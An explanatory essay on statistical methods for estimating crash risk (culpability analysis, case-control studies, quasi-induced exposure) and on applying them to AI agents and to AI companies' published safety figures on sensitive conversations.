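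Knowing who was responsible can also bias the information about the factor. Gil-Jardiné and colleagues asked 954 injured drivers in a Bordeaux emergency department what they had been thinking about just before the crash. The interviewers didn't know who was responsible, because the researchers calculated the scores later. But the drivers presumably had a good idea, and those who had caused a crash might offer a distracting thought as an excuse. The odds ratio for disturbing thoughts was 2.51. The researchers also asked how much the drivers' minds wandered in everyday life, because that is less useful as an excuse, and found a smaller odds ratio of 1.62.

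### Cannabis and culpability: two opposite answers

Two Australian studies used much the same method and reached opposite conclusions about cannabis. Longo, Hunter and colleagues (2000), in *The prevalence of alcohol, cannabinoids, benzodiazepines and stimulants amongst injured drivers*, tested blood from 2,500 injured drivers in South Australia for THC, the ingredient of cannabis that produces the high. Drummer and colleagues (2004) studied 3,398 drivers killed in three other states and excluded 188 as contributory. White took these numbers from the two studies, leaving out anyone who had also taken alcohol or another drug.

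| | Culpable | Non-culpable | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured drivers, THC only | 21 | 23 | 0.82 (0.5–1.5) |
| Injured drivers, drug-free | 996 | 891 | |
| Killed drivers, THC only | 51 | 5 | 3.16 (1.3–8.0) |
| Killed drivers, drug-free | 1,214 | 376 | |

After adjusting for age, sex and type of crash, Drummer and colleagues put the odds ratio at 2.7. For drivers with at least 5 nanograms of THC per millilitre of blood, it was 6.6, with an interval from 1.5 to 28. In the South Australian study, cannabis alone didn't significantly increase culpability, and cannabis combined with alcohol didn't increase it significantly more than alcohol alone. The study did find that the share of culpable drivers rose with blood alcohol level and was higher among drivers with normal medical doses or more of benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives.

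The result for killed drivers depends on the five non-culpable drivers with THC. If the coders had put three more of the 56 in that group, the unadjusted odds ratio would have been 1.9.

White also objects that laboratories tested routinely for THC only towards the end of the ten-year study, while the drug-free drivers came from all ten years. He calls this a serious error, but it would bias the result only if the ratio of culpable to non-culpable drug-free drivers had changed over that time. To explain the whole effect, the ratio among the later drug-free drivers would have to be about ten to one instead of three to one, which is hard to believe.

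White's other objection is that many killed drivers went untested, at least in the early years, and that police may have concentrated on those who seemed responsible. That alone would not distort the odds ratio, which stays the same if researchers sample one column more heavily than the other, as it did when the sample of uneventful trips shrank to a tenth. The odds ratio is distorted if police are especially likely to test drivers who seem both responsible *and* intoxicated. White thinks they are, and he may well be right.

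Confounding is a problem in all these studies. In the French data for 2011, the unadjusted odds ratio for cannabis was 3.45, but it fell to 1.65 once Martin and colleagues adjusted for alcohol, age, sex, vehicle type and time of day. More than half of the responsible drivers with THC in their blood had also been drinking.

### Checking against drivers who did not crash

A *case-control study* replaces the non-culpable drivers with drivers who haven't crashed. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (Lacey, Kelley-Baker and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest American case-control study of drugs and driving. For 20 months, research teams in Virginia Beach went to crashes at all hours and tested more than 3,000 of the drivers involved, at the scene or later. A week after each crash, they returned to the same spot at the same time of day and tested two drivers travelling in the same direction.

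Before adjustment, the odds of crashing were 1.25 times as high for drivers with THC in their system as for those without it. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and alcohol, the odds ratio was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.22. Alcohol at the US legal limit roughly quadrupled the risk.

Part of the gap between this result and the French 1.65 arises because the French figure covers only crashes for which the driver was responsible, while this one covers all crashes. About 54% of the French drivers with neither alcohol nor cannabis were responsible, so Rogeberg and Elvik's formula converts 1.65 to about 1.35 for all crashes. That is still above the Virginia Beach interval, but the French estimate's interval is wide.

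The crashes also differed greatly in severity. All the French crashes were fatal. In Virginia Beach, 66% of the crash-involved drivers were in crashes that only damaged property and under 1% were in fatal ones, according to NHTSA's summary of the results, *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk Study*. A drug might have little effect on the number of minor crashes but a larger effect on the number of deaths. Lacey and colleagues add that THC can stay in the body long after its effects wear off. Their drug-positive group therefore probably included drivers who were no longer impaired, which would pull the estimate towards 1.

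Case-control studies avoid judging responsibility, but they need volunteers. White reports that almost 18% of crash-involved drivers in Virginia Beach were not tested because of refusal or rejection, compared with 6% of control drivers. If people who refused were more likely to have taken drugs, the study underestimated the risk. Culpability studies can often use blood that hospitals or coroners take anyway.

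Single-vehicle crashes cause a different problem for culpability studies. Someone who drives into a tree at 2 a.m. is nearly always culpable, but few other cars are around to be hit, so the non-culpable drivers come mostly from busier times. If cannabis had no effect on crash risk, but 12% of night drivers and 4% of day drivers had used it, comparing culpable night drivers with non-culpable day drivers would give an odds ratio of 3.3, entirely because cannabis use is more common among night drivers.

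*Limits of the quasi-induced exposure method* (Lenguerrand, Martin and colleagues, 2008) examined this issue by applying two designs to data on 10,748 drivers from French fatal crashes between 2001 and 2003. The first compared all the responsible drivers with all the non-responsible ones. The paper called this a standard case-control approach, but unlike the Virginia Beach study, it used only drivers who had crashed. The second split the crashes by type and matched the two drivers in each two-vehicle crash, so that both were on the same road at the same moment. Both designs linked cannabis and alcohol to causing fatal crashes, but the paper concluded that the two designs are not equivalent because they select different drivers.

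For cannabis the difference was small. White calculates from their figures that THC was twice as common in single-vehicle crashes as in two-vehicle crashes with one clearly responsible driver, which could easily have inflated the usual estimate. But the matched drivers gave an odds ratio of 1.70, compared with 1.78 in the earlier analysis of all the crashes.

Culpability and case-control studies agree fairly well on average. White and Burns (2021), in *How does cannabis affect road crash risk?*, combined 13 culpability studies and 4 case-control studies. After a later correction, the odds ratio was 1.41 for the culpability studies and 1.45 for the case-control studies, though the second could be due to chance. They then scored each culpability study for bias and estimated that an unbiased study would find an odds ratio of 0.75. Taken literally, this would mean that cannabis makes drivers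 safer, which is hard to reconcile with experiments in which it slows their reactions. The interval around the estimate, 0.48 to 1.19, also allows for no effect or a small increase in risk.

White's scoring of bias calls for some caution. In his 2017 review he admitted to a "null-hypothesis bias", and he didn't look for bias in studies with odds ratios below 1 because he thought the likely biases all pushed upwards. But random errors in scoring responsibility usually lower a raised odds ratio, as does THC that remains in the body after the high has worn off. Cannabis probably increases crash risk somewhat, but these biases can produce or hide an increase of about 20% or 40%. Alcohol is a much better test of the method, and its effect is large in both kinds of study.

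### A proposal: agents that act without approval

Culpability analysis could help show whether AI agents cause more harm when they act without a human approving each important step. The design below is a proposal with invented numbers. It compares incidents with and without one factor, whereas the methods in the next section compare whole groups of drivers or systems.

A company would collect incidents from its coding agent and remove every sign of whether approval was on. Reviewers would then score each incident for factors that might excuse the agent, such as unclear instructions, a faulty tool or a very difficult task, and divide the incidents into two groups.

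| | Caused by the agent | Caused by something else |
|---|---|---|
| No human approval | 90 | 60 |
| Human approval required | 60 | 60 |

The odds ratio is 1.5, but its confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 2.4, so 270 incidents would not be enough to rule out chance. Twice as many incidents in the same proportions would narrow the interval to between 1.1 and 2.1.

The company would need:

- **The approval setting at the moment of the harmful action**, taken from logs, because users may misremember it or have a reason to misreport it.
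- **A detailed account of each incident without clues to the setting.** A line showing that the user clicked "approve" would give it away, and so might a long pause before an action.
- **Incidents that were not the agent's fault.** Companies may not bother to log these, but the method can't work without them.
- **The type of task, the user's experience and the agent's version.** People may switch approval off mainly for easy jobs, which would make unsupervised agents look safer than they are.

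The incidents in the right-hand column need careful selection. A person who checks each step before approving it may notice a mistyped account number or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, so approval would reduce those incidents too and break the random-sample assumption. Failures of an outside service are a better choice if approval could neither prevent them nor limit the damage.

Outages occur in proportion to the time an agent spends working, so using them would compare the two settings per hour of work. An agent that works without approval may finish more tasks in an hour, so it could look worse on this measure even if it does no more harm per task.

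Missed incidents could also distort the odds ratio. With nobody watching, some of the agent's own mistakes may go unnoticed, while outages are recorded automatically. If people missed a third of the agent-caused incidents when approval was off, the true count would be 135 rather than the 90 in the table, and the true odds ratio would be 2.25, assuming they noticed every other incident.

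## Induced exposure: estimating relative risk without mileage

Culpability analysis compares how common one factor, such as a drug, is among drivers who caused their crashes and drivers who did not. The same arithmetic can compare whole groups of drivers, vehicles or companies when nobody knows how far each group drove. The drivers whom other people hit show who was on the road. If 5% of those drivers are women over 70, then women over 70 probably do about 5% of the driving.

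Researchers call this method *quasi-induced exposure*. Its main statistic is the **relative involvement ratio**:

**involvement ratio = group's share of at-fault drivers ÷ group's share of not-at-fault drivers**

A group with a ratio above 1 causes more crashes than its share of the driving would predict.

Rear-end crashes are a convenient example because the driver behind is usually, but not always, at fault. PARTS, a partnership through which carmakers and the US road-safety regulator share data, has published the ages of drivers in such crashes. The first two columns of figures come from its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), and the ratios are calculated from them.

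| Driver's age | Share of striking drivers | Share of struck drivers | Involvement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–24 | 24.3% | 11.7% | 2.08 |
| 35–54 | 30.4% | 40.1% | 0.76 |

Dividing 2.08 by 0.76 gives 2.7. For the same exposure, the young drivers ran into the vehicle ahead 2.7 times as often as the middle-aged ones. This is the odds ratio from culpability analysis, and the unknown mileage cancels in the same way.

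Comparing two groups with each other is more useful than looking at either group's ratio alone, because each ratio compares the group with the average driver in the data. If young drivers became safer, the middle-aged drivers' ratio would rise towards 1 even if they drove as before. Similarly, a company that advertised its involvement ratio could see it improve because a competitor got worse.

The method is especially useful for groups that a mileage survey is unlikely to measure well, such as people who drive on a suspended licence and may not admit how far they go. Jiang's 2005 doctoral dissertation, *An Investigation of the Underlying Assumptions of Quasi-Induced Exposure*, describes how DeYoung and colleagues studied these drivers using fatal two-vehicle crashes in California. Drivers with suspended or revoked licences made up 8.8% of the innocent drivers, and their involvement ratio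 was 3.7 times that of drivers with valid licences. Some of the excess may arise because police are quicker to blame a driver they know is suspended. Each such mistake adds a suspended driver to the at-fault group and removes one from the innocent group, and both changes raise the ratio.

### Thorpe's formula and its replacement

Thorpe proposed the original version, *induced exposure*, in 1964, and it needed no fault labels at all. He assumed that drivers are responsible for their single-vehicle crashes, and that each group causes the same share of collisions as it has of single-vehicle crashes. Call that share S. Half of the drivers in two-vehicle collisions are responsible and half are innocent, so a group's share of all drivers in collisions, T, is the average of S and its share of exposure, E:

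**T = (S + E) ÷ 2, and therefore E = 2T − S**

A group with 20% of the single-vehicle crashes and 15% of the drivers in collisions would have 10% of the exposure. But a group with 30% of the single-vehicle crashes and 12% of the drivers in collisions would have −6%, which is impossible. Frank Haight pointed out this flaw in 1971. Jiang's example of such a group is young people who drink and drive late at night, when there are few other cars to hit and most of their crashes involve only their own vehicle.

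Kentucky data later showed that the assumption fails badly. In 1997 Stamatiadis and Deacon found that drivers over 75 had a share of single-vehicle crashes only 0.31 times their share of multi-vehicle crashes. For large combination trucks, the ratio was 1.83. Thorpe's formula would put the older drivers' share of exposure at 169% of their share of multi-vehicle crashes, and the trucks' at 17% of theirs.

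Carr had already found a better approach in 1969, when he used Ontario police reports to decide which driver in each collision was responsible. Haight called this version "quasi-induced exposure" to distinguish it from Thorpe's. Carr's version doesn't rely on single-vehicle crashes, but it has every weakness of the fault labels it uses.

### What has to be true

Quasi-induced exposure gives the right answer under these conditions:

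- Each crash has one at-fault driver and one innocent driver. Researchers discard crashes in which both drivers, or neither, contributed.
- Whoever assigns fault treats all groups alike.
- The groups drive in similar places at similar times, or the analyst compares them separately by place and time.
- Other people hit each group in proportion to its exposure.

Analysts can partly check the last two conditions by looking at who hits whom. Lighthizer did this in 1989 for cars and pickup trucks on Interstate 94 in Michigan, and Jiang reproduces the counts.

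| | Innocent driver in a car | Innocent driver in a pickup | Pickups as a share of vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault driver in a car | 893 | 78 | 8.0% |
| At-fault driver in a pickup | 105 | 11 | 9.5% |

If pickups travelled mainly on stretches or at hours when other pickups were common, at-fault pickup drivers would hit pickups far more often than at-fault car drivers do. *Statistical methods to support induced exposure analyses of traffic accident data* (1993) shows that the standard test for independence between rows and columns applies to such tables. Here the two percentages are close enough that chance would produce a larger gap more than half the time. But with only 116 at-fault pickup drivers, the test could easily miss moderate clustering.

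However large the sample, this test also can't detect a bias that is the same for every kind of driver. Suppose all kinds of drivers hit pickups 50% more often than the pickups' mileage warrants, perhaps because pickups' tail lights are hard to see. Both percentages rise and the table still passes the test, but the pickups' involvement ratio is about a third too low.

Differences in speed can cause this sort of bias. Jiang notes that cars on freeways travel about 7 mph faster than heavy trucks on average, so they catch up with trucks more often than trucks catch up with them. Cars therefore hit trucks more often than trucks hit cars, which raises the cars' involvement ratio and lowers the trucks'. A robotaxi that keeps to the speed limit among speeding drivers would have its ratio lowered in the same way. Running into fewer cars is a real safety gain, but being hit from behind more often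 would make that gain look larger than it is.

### Checking innocent drivers against the traffic

Several researchers have compared innocent drivers with independent observations of who is on the road. *Validating the representativeness assumption of the quasi-induced exposure method* (2021) compared them with a national field survey of people in vehicles. Innocent drivers in crashes of all severities did not differ significantly from the survey in sex or vehicle type, but the age distributions were only "marginally similar".

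*Validation of not-at-fault driver representativeness assumption for quasi-induced exposure* (2019) compares the same survey with fatal crashes. Its favourable conclusion applies to innocent drivers in crashes of three or more vehicles, excluding the first innocent driver in each crash. These drivers matched the survey on sex, vehicle type, time and type of road, and their ages differed little in practice. Most applications use innocent drivers from two-vehicle crashes, so this result supports the usual method only indirectly. Fatal crashes are also a difficult test because they probably over-represent frail older people.

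Jiang used a change in the law to test whether innocent drivers track exposure over time. From April 1997, Michigan phased in a rule that stopped most 16-year-olds from driving alone between midnight and 5 a.m. If the method works, 16-year-olds should have become rarer among innocent drivers at those hours. The number of innocent 16-year-old drivers fell from an average of 70 a year in 1994–1996 to 25 in 2000–2002, a drop of 64%, while the number of innocent drivers of all ages fell by 22%.

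Jiang's counts also suggest that the law reduced crashes because fewer 16-year-olds drove at night, rather than by making them safer drivers. The number who caused two-vehicle crashes at those hours fell by 59%, almost as much as the number who were innocent parties. Their involvement ratio was about 1.8 before the law and 2.0 after it, a difference small enough to be chance. Someone with only the count of crashes they caused might have concluded that the law made them better drivers. Nobody measured how much less the 16-year-olds drove at night, so the test confirms that their night driving fell but not by how much.

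All these checks concern groups such as the young, men or truck drivers, so they are weaker evidence for comparisons between technologies. Even if the innocent drivers matched the traffic perfectly by age and sex, other people might still hit a car more or less often because of how its software brakes.

### Crashes that a safety feature cannot affect

Researchers studying a safety feature usually don't use fault labels. They compare the number of crashes the feature should prevent with the number of *control crashes*, which it should not affect. For example, automatic emergency braking should stop a car from hitting the one ahead but should make little difference to how often other vehicles hit it from behind. The number of times other vehicles hit equipped cars from behind can therefore serve as a proxy for how much those cars are driven.

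PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) applies this design to police-reported crashes in 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking had 49.1% fewer crashes in which they struck the vehicle ahead, with an interval from 48.5% to 49.7%. The interval is narrow because the analysis includes more than 580,000 striking vehicles.

For serious crashes, the researchers kept the same control group, which included minor hits from behind. Control crashes only have to represent exposure, and minor ones do that as well as serious ones.

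The partnership could also check the method against odometer readings, which is rarely possible. Nine carmakers supplied mileage for 8.6 million vehicles. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) gives the totals used to calculate these unadjusted rates.

| | With emergency braking | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 66.8 billion | 23.7 billion | |
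| Struck the vehicle ahead | 6,104 | 5,213 | |
| Struck from behind | 25,925 | 10,502 | |
| Striking crashes per billion miles | 91 | 220 | 0.415 |
| Struck crashes per billion miles | 388 | 443 | 0.876 |
| Striking crashes per struck crash | 0.235 | 0.496 | 0.474 |

If the control crashes were perfect, the ratio for struck crashes would be 1 and the other two ratios would be equal. But other vehicles hit the equipped cars 12% less often per mile, so the induced-exposure ratio comes out too high:

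**induced-exposure ratio = striking ratio per mile ÷ struck ratio per mile = 0.415 ÷ 0.876 = 0.474**

Some of this discrepancy arose because the equipped cars were newer and more common in some states. After adjusting for model year, calendar year, state and fleet ownership, the researchers estimated a reduction in striking crashes of 50% by mileage and 48% by induced exposure. The reduction in struck crashes shrank to 6%, with an interval from 1% to 10%, and in a version of the analysis with each vehicle treated separately, the interval included zero. Collision warnings might explain the remaining reduction by leading drivers to brake earlier and more gently, giving the driver behind more time. The mileage data did not identify drivers, so it is also possible that the cars with emergency braking had more careful owners.

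An error of this size hardly matters for a feature that halves crashes, but it matters a great deal for lane-keeping assistance, which PARTS credits with about 5% fewer single-vehicle crashes in which the car leaves the road. If the control crashes had also fallen by 6%, the true reduction would be about 11%. The control group is also less suitable here. Cars tend to leave the road in rural areas with high speed limits, whereas rear-end crashes need traffic, so the number of rear-end hits is a poor measure of how much someone drives on empty country roads. PARTS also cites research suggesting that the method's assumptions may fail for fatal crashes, and plans to use a different measure of exposure for those.

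Induced exposure is still useful when odometer readings are available, because it lets an analyst adjust for conditions that an odometer doesn't record. A police report usually gives the driver's age, the weather and the light for both the struck and the striking cars.

### How often driverless cars hit the car in front

Jang used rear-end crashes to compare automated cars with human drivers without knowing the mileage of either. The analysis covered severe crashes involving driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, counting any crash that led to a tow as severe. For every 100 times another vehicle hit a driverless car from behind, a driverless car hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times (ratio 0.121, interval 0.05 to 0.23).

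The corresponding ratio for human drivers was necessarily 1.000, because every rear-end crash between two human drivers has one striking car and one struck car.

The result changes little under other definitions of which crashes were serious enough to include, which gave ratios from 0.077 to 0.150. Without the dominant operator, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.45, so the evidence about the smaller companies is weak.

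The ratio of 0.121 measures relative risk only if other drivers run into driverless cars as often per mile as they run into each other. Neither Jang nor Teoh and colleagues tested this assumption, but the IIHS team's rates for Waymo allow a rough check.

| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck the vehicle ahead, per million miles | 0.04 (2 crashes) | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
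| Struck from behind, per million miles | 0.26 (13 crashes) | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often. If the second figure is right, being struck was not proportional to mileage, and induced exposure would have given a relative risk of 0.09 ÷ 0.60 = 0.15 instead of the per-mile ratio of 0.09. The counts give the same result directly, as 2 ÷ 13. The method would therefore have understated Waymo's advantage, giving a reduction of 85% instead of 91%.

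This check uses very little data. The interval for struck crashes just includes 1, so the true rate could be the same as for human drivers. With only two striking crashes, the interval around 0.15 runs from about 0.03 to 0.7. The samples also differ. Jang included every company and applied fixed severity criteria, while the IIHS team's rates cover only Waymo and depend on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would have reported.

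Jang worries about a bias in the opposite direction. If driverless cars brake abruptly, other drivers will hit them more often, and the ratio will make them look better than they are. Jang found that automated cars were stationary at impact in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, and concluded that there was no such bias in the data. But a car that brakes hard in moving traffic may still be rolling when the car behind hits it, so a low share of stationary cars doesn't rule out abrupt braking. The mileage figures are better evidence against the bias, at least for Waymo, because there is no sign in them that other drivers hit its cars unusually often.

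Abrupt braking could explain all of Jang's result only if other drivers ran into driverless cars about eight times as often per mile as they ran into human-driven ones. At the upper end of Jang's interval, the ratio would still have to be more than four. Other drivers probably ran into Waymo's cars less often per mile than into human-driven ones, and the upper end of the interval for Waymo's rate is about equal to the human rate. The finding that driverless cars seldom hit the car in front is therefore much more certain than the exact figure of 0.121.

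The ratio per mile may also not be the fairer one. Other drivers may have hit Waymo's cars less often because the cars slow down smoothly, in which case 0.09 is the better estimate. But if Waymo drove more of its miles in light traffic, its cars had fewer vehicles both behind and in front of them. Dividing by struck crashes would then correct for the lack of traffic, and 0.15 would be a better measure of how well the cars drive. The published mileage isn't split between busy and quiet roads, so it can't show which explanation is right.

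### Control events for AI systems

According to PARTS, an ideal control crash would occur at random as exposure increases. An AI equivalent would be an event that becomes more frequent as people use a system more, but is unrelated to how well the system behaves. No standard control event exists for AI, so the candidates below are suggestions.

| Control event | Exposure it represents | How it can mislead |
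|---|---|---|
| Server outage that interrupts a task | Time spent working | One long outage can outweigh a year of short ones |
| Failed call to an outside service | Number of calls | An agent that makes needless calls seems to do more work |
| Billing error on a user's account | Number of accounts | Light and heavy users count the same |
| Ordinary task drawn at random from the logs | Number of tasks | Only the company can draw the sample |

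In this invented example, two companies' agents pay suppliers through the same payment service, which sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the agents. Neither company publishes its number of payments, but both publish these counts.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the agent got wrong | 30 | 45 |
| Payments that failed at the payment service | 200 | 600 |
| Wrong payments per service failure | 0.15 | 0.075 |

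Agent B made more mistakes in total, but its number of service failures suggests that it handled three times as many payments as Agent A. Agent A was therefore about twice as likely to get a payment wrong, with an interval from roughly 1.2 to 3.3 times.

Now suppose that agent B retries failed payments automatically and logs a failure only when the retry fails too. If half of its failures never reach the log, the true number is 1,200, and agent A is four times as likely as agent B to make a mistake. Agent B, the better version, would have looked worse than it was because the log left out failures that it fixed by retrying. The payment service's own records would avoid this problem because they would include every failed call, whichever agent made it and whatever the agent did next.

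A company could test a control event the way PARTS tested rear-end hits. The company knows how many tasks each version of its agent has run, so it can check whether service failures per task are the same for the old version and the new one. If they are, outsiders have some reason to trust the same control event at companies that keep their task counts secret. The check would have to cover several kinds of customer, since one business may make far more calls per task than another.

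The control events should also come from the same kind of use as the harm. Login failures might show how many people use a chatbot, but they would be a poor measure of how many talk to it about suicide, just as rear-end crashes are a poor measure of driving on empty roads. A random sample of conversations about self-harm would be a much better comparison group for that harm, if the company selects them by what the user wrote and not by whether the chatbot's answer caused trouble.

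If a business can assign tasks at random, it needs no control events. Suppose it sends each incoming request to agent A or agent B by coin toss. Both agents then receive about the same mix and number of easy and hard tasks, so the ratio of their harmful events estimates the ratio of their risks, even if nobody publishes the total number of requests. If agent A receives 70% of the requests and agent B 30%, the analyst first divides each agent's count of harmful events by its share.

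The nearest equivalent of a two-car crash is a failed transaction between two agents, such as when one company's purchasing agent sends a malformed order to another's sales agent. Reviewers could label one agent as the source of the failure and the other as its victim, then calculate an involvement ratio for each developer. The ratio would be meaningful only if agents met roughly at random. If a careful buyer refuses to deal with a badly made agent, that agent will also be missing from the victims.

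### Why incident databases cannot supply the innocent party

Public AI incident databases contain almost no events that could serve as controls. The AI Incident Database, for example, includes only events that implicate an AI system. If a patient slips on a wet floor in a hospital that uses an AI system to plan its operating lists, nobody submits the case, and the editors would be right to reject it.

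This rule suits an archive of AI failures, but it leaves out one of the two figures the calculation needs. In the rear-end crashes above, drivers aged 14 to 24 were 24.3% of the drivers who ran into someone and 11.7% of the drivers who were struck. Without the second figure, a reader couldn't tell whether young people drive badly or just drive a lot. Similarly, if an AI company has 24% of the entries in an incident database, a reader can't tell whether its systems are worse or just used more.

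The "issues" and "variants" that McGregor and colleagues proposed don't fill the gap, because neither category covers events in which an AI system was present and blameless. False accusations also involve a system that did nothing wrong, but they are a poor substitute because people are more likely to suspect a famous product, so the number of cases would reflect its reputation as well as its use.

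Federal crash reports have been better suited to the method because companies had to report crashes regardless of who caused them. The revised order of June 2025 makes them less suitable because it excludes some minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one. The reports will therefore include fewer struck automated vehicles relative to striking ones. This will raise the striking ratio even if nothing changes on the road, unless analysts apply the same minimum severity to both groups, as Jang did.

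Deliberate attacks are poor control events, even when the AI system didn't cause them, because hackers and fraudsters usually choose their targets, while an at-fault driver doesn't choose whom to hit. Suppose two chatbots get the same amount of use and each makes 40 harmful mistakes, but one has weak security and attracts 80 attacks while the other attracts 20. If attacks were used as control events, the weakly protected chatbot would appear to get four times as much use and make a quarter as many mistakes per use, only because attackers found it easier to break into.

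## Reading AI companies' safety figures

AI companies know how much people use their products, so they can publish rates, while incident databases can publish only counts. To interpret a rate, a reader needs to know what the company counted, what measure of exposure it divided by, what detector it used to find events, and whose standard it used to decide which ones qualified.

### Suicidal conversations on ChatGPT

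In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It published the estimate in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which announced an update meant to improve the chatbot's answers to people in distress. The Decoder, a technology news site, put ChatGPT's weekly users at roughly 800 million, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

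Readers can't work out a yearly total from that weekly number. The total could be anywhere from 1.2 million people, if the same people had such conversations every week, to 62 million, if different people had them each week. Only OpenAI could narrow the range, by following users from week to week.

The company also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This is a third of the percentage of users in the weekly count, but it doesn't mean the problem is smaller. One alarming message is enough to include a person in that count, while everyone's messages about recipes and homework lower the message rate. If the average user sent 30 messages a week, all users together would send 24 billion, and 0.05% of those is 12 million, or ten for each of the 1.2 million people in the weekly count. The true average is probably lower than ten because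 the message figure also includes implicit signs, so some of the 12 million messages would come from people outside the 1.2 million.

The choice of unit also affects which problem looks more common. Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appear among 0.15% of weekly users too, but in only 0.03% of messages. For possible psychosis or mania, the figures are 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The three user percentages add up to 0.37%, or about 3 million people, but some people show more than one kind of sign, so the number with at least one is between 1.2 million and 3 million.

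Software has to find these conversations, and it flags some that don't qualify and misses some that do. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that qualify, and *recall* (also called sensitivity) is the share of qualifying conversations that the software flags. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to get useful recall, much as a screening test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

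If the software wrongly flags one in every 1,000 users who have shown no sign of suicidal intent, 800 million users would produce about 800,000 false alarms, two-thirds of the 1.2 million. If it also misses half of the real cases, the remaining 400,000 flags would be only half of the 800,000 real cases. The software would classify more than 99.8% of users correctly but overstate the number of real cases by half. OpenAI didn't give the software's precision or recall with its estimate, or say whether it had corrected the 0.15% for such errors. It did warn that small differences in measurement can significantly affect figures for such rare events, and that its estimates might change materially.

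### From distress to harm

The 0.15% describes ChatGPT's users, not its behaviour. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will encounter a lot of it. A chatbot that always answered perfectly could have the same 0.15%, or a higher figure if people in distress came to trust it. Getting from distress to harm takes two more numbers:

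**people harmed = people at risk × share who get a bad answer × share of those whom the answer makes worse off**

OpenAI estimated that its recent changes had cut the rate of answers falling short of its standard by 65% in real use, but it did not publish the rate before or after, so readers can't calculate how many such answers remain. If 10% of answers had fallen short before, 3.5% still would, which is 42,000 a week if each of the 1.2 million people gets one answer. If 1% had fallen short before, the number would now be 4,200 a week.

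OpenAI did not estimate how often a bad answer leaves someone worse off. Good answers may also prevent harm that would have happened without a chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that a full analysis should subtract this prevented harm.

OpenAI sets its own standard for a bad answer. It writes detailed guides to good and bad responses and has outside clinicians review them. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated responses, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If each approved half of the responses, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each approved 80%, chance would produce 68% agreement, and kappa would be at most 0.28. With this much disagreement, nobody can measure an absolute failure rate to within a few percentage points. Comparing two versions of a model is easier if the same people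 or software judge both.

### Anthropic's rate, and Google's missing one

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a rate that is closer to measuring what the chatbot does. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead users to distorted beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. Anthropic calls the potential severe when the AI's influence is extensive enough to fundamentally compromise the person's own judgement. The Decoder reports the rate for each type, from which the approximate number of conversations can be calculated.

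| Severe potential for | Rate | Conversations out of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Milder forms appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations, at least 18 times as often as any severe form. The figures therefore depend heavily on where the researchers drew the line between mild and severe.

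With this many conversations, chance adds an uncertainty of only about 6% in either direction to the count of 1,150 cases. Mistakes by the software that classified the conversations could matter much more. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, about 750 of the 1,150 cases would be false alarms.

Anthropic's study also counts conversations that might lead to harm. In one example, a chatbot drafts a confrontational message, which the user sends as written and may later regret. The study measured how often conversations carried such a risk, not how many people were harmed.

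The figure of 1 in 1,300 conversations isn't comparable to OpenAI's 0.15% of users, because the two companies looked for different things and one figure counts conversations while the other counts users. If people hold ten conversations a week, 1 in 1,300 conversations could involve as many as 1 in 130 weekly users, or far fewer if a small group accounts for most of the cases. The Decoder also reports a calculation that applies the Claude rates to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and gets about 76,000 conversations a day. This assumes that ChatGPT and its users behave like Claude and its users, which the study of Claude can't establish.

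Google had published no comparable figure for its chatbot Gemini by May 2026, at least on suicidal conversations, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

### Failure rates on hard tests

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement also reports a test on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which the updated model met the company's standard 91% of the time. OpenAI chose conversations that were especially likely to draw out bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The remaining 9% is therefore not an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails suicidal people who write to it.

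Testing this way is useful because it produces more failures to study. If a model gives a bad answer in one relevant conversation out of 1,000, a researcher would have to read 100,000 of them to find about 100 failures. A test that the model fails a tenth of the time produces about as many from 1,000 conversations, and it lets researchers compare two versions of the model on the same material.

OpenAI published both kinds of result, so readers can check how well the tests predicted the improvement in real use. The drops in the test column below come from the published scores.

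| | Failures on hard tests, before and after | Drop on tests | Drop in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The improvement on self-harm and suicide was about the same in the tests and in real use. On the other two topics, the tests make the improvement look larger than it was. On psychosis and mania, for example, 35% of the earlier failures remained in real use, compared with 11% on the tests.

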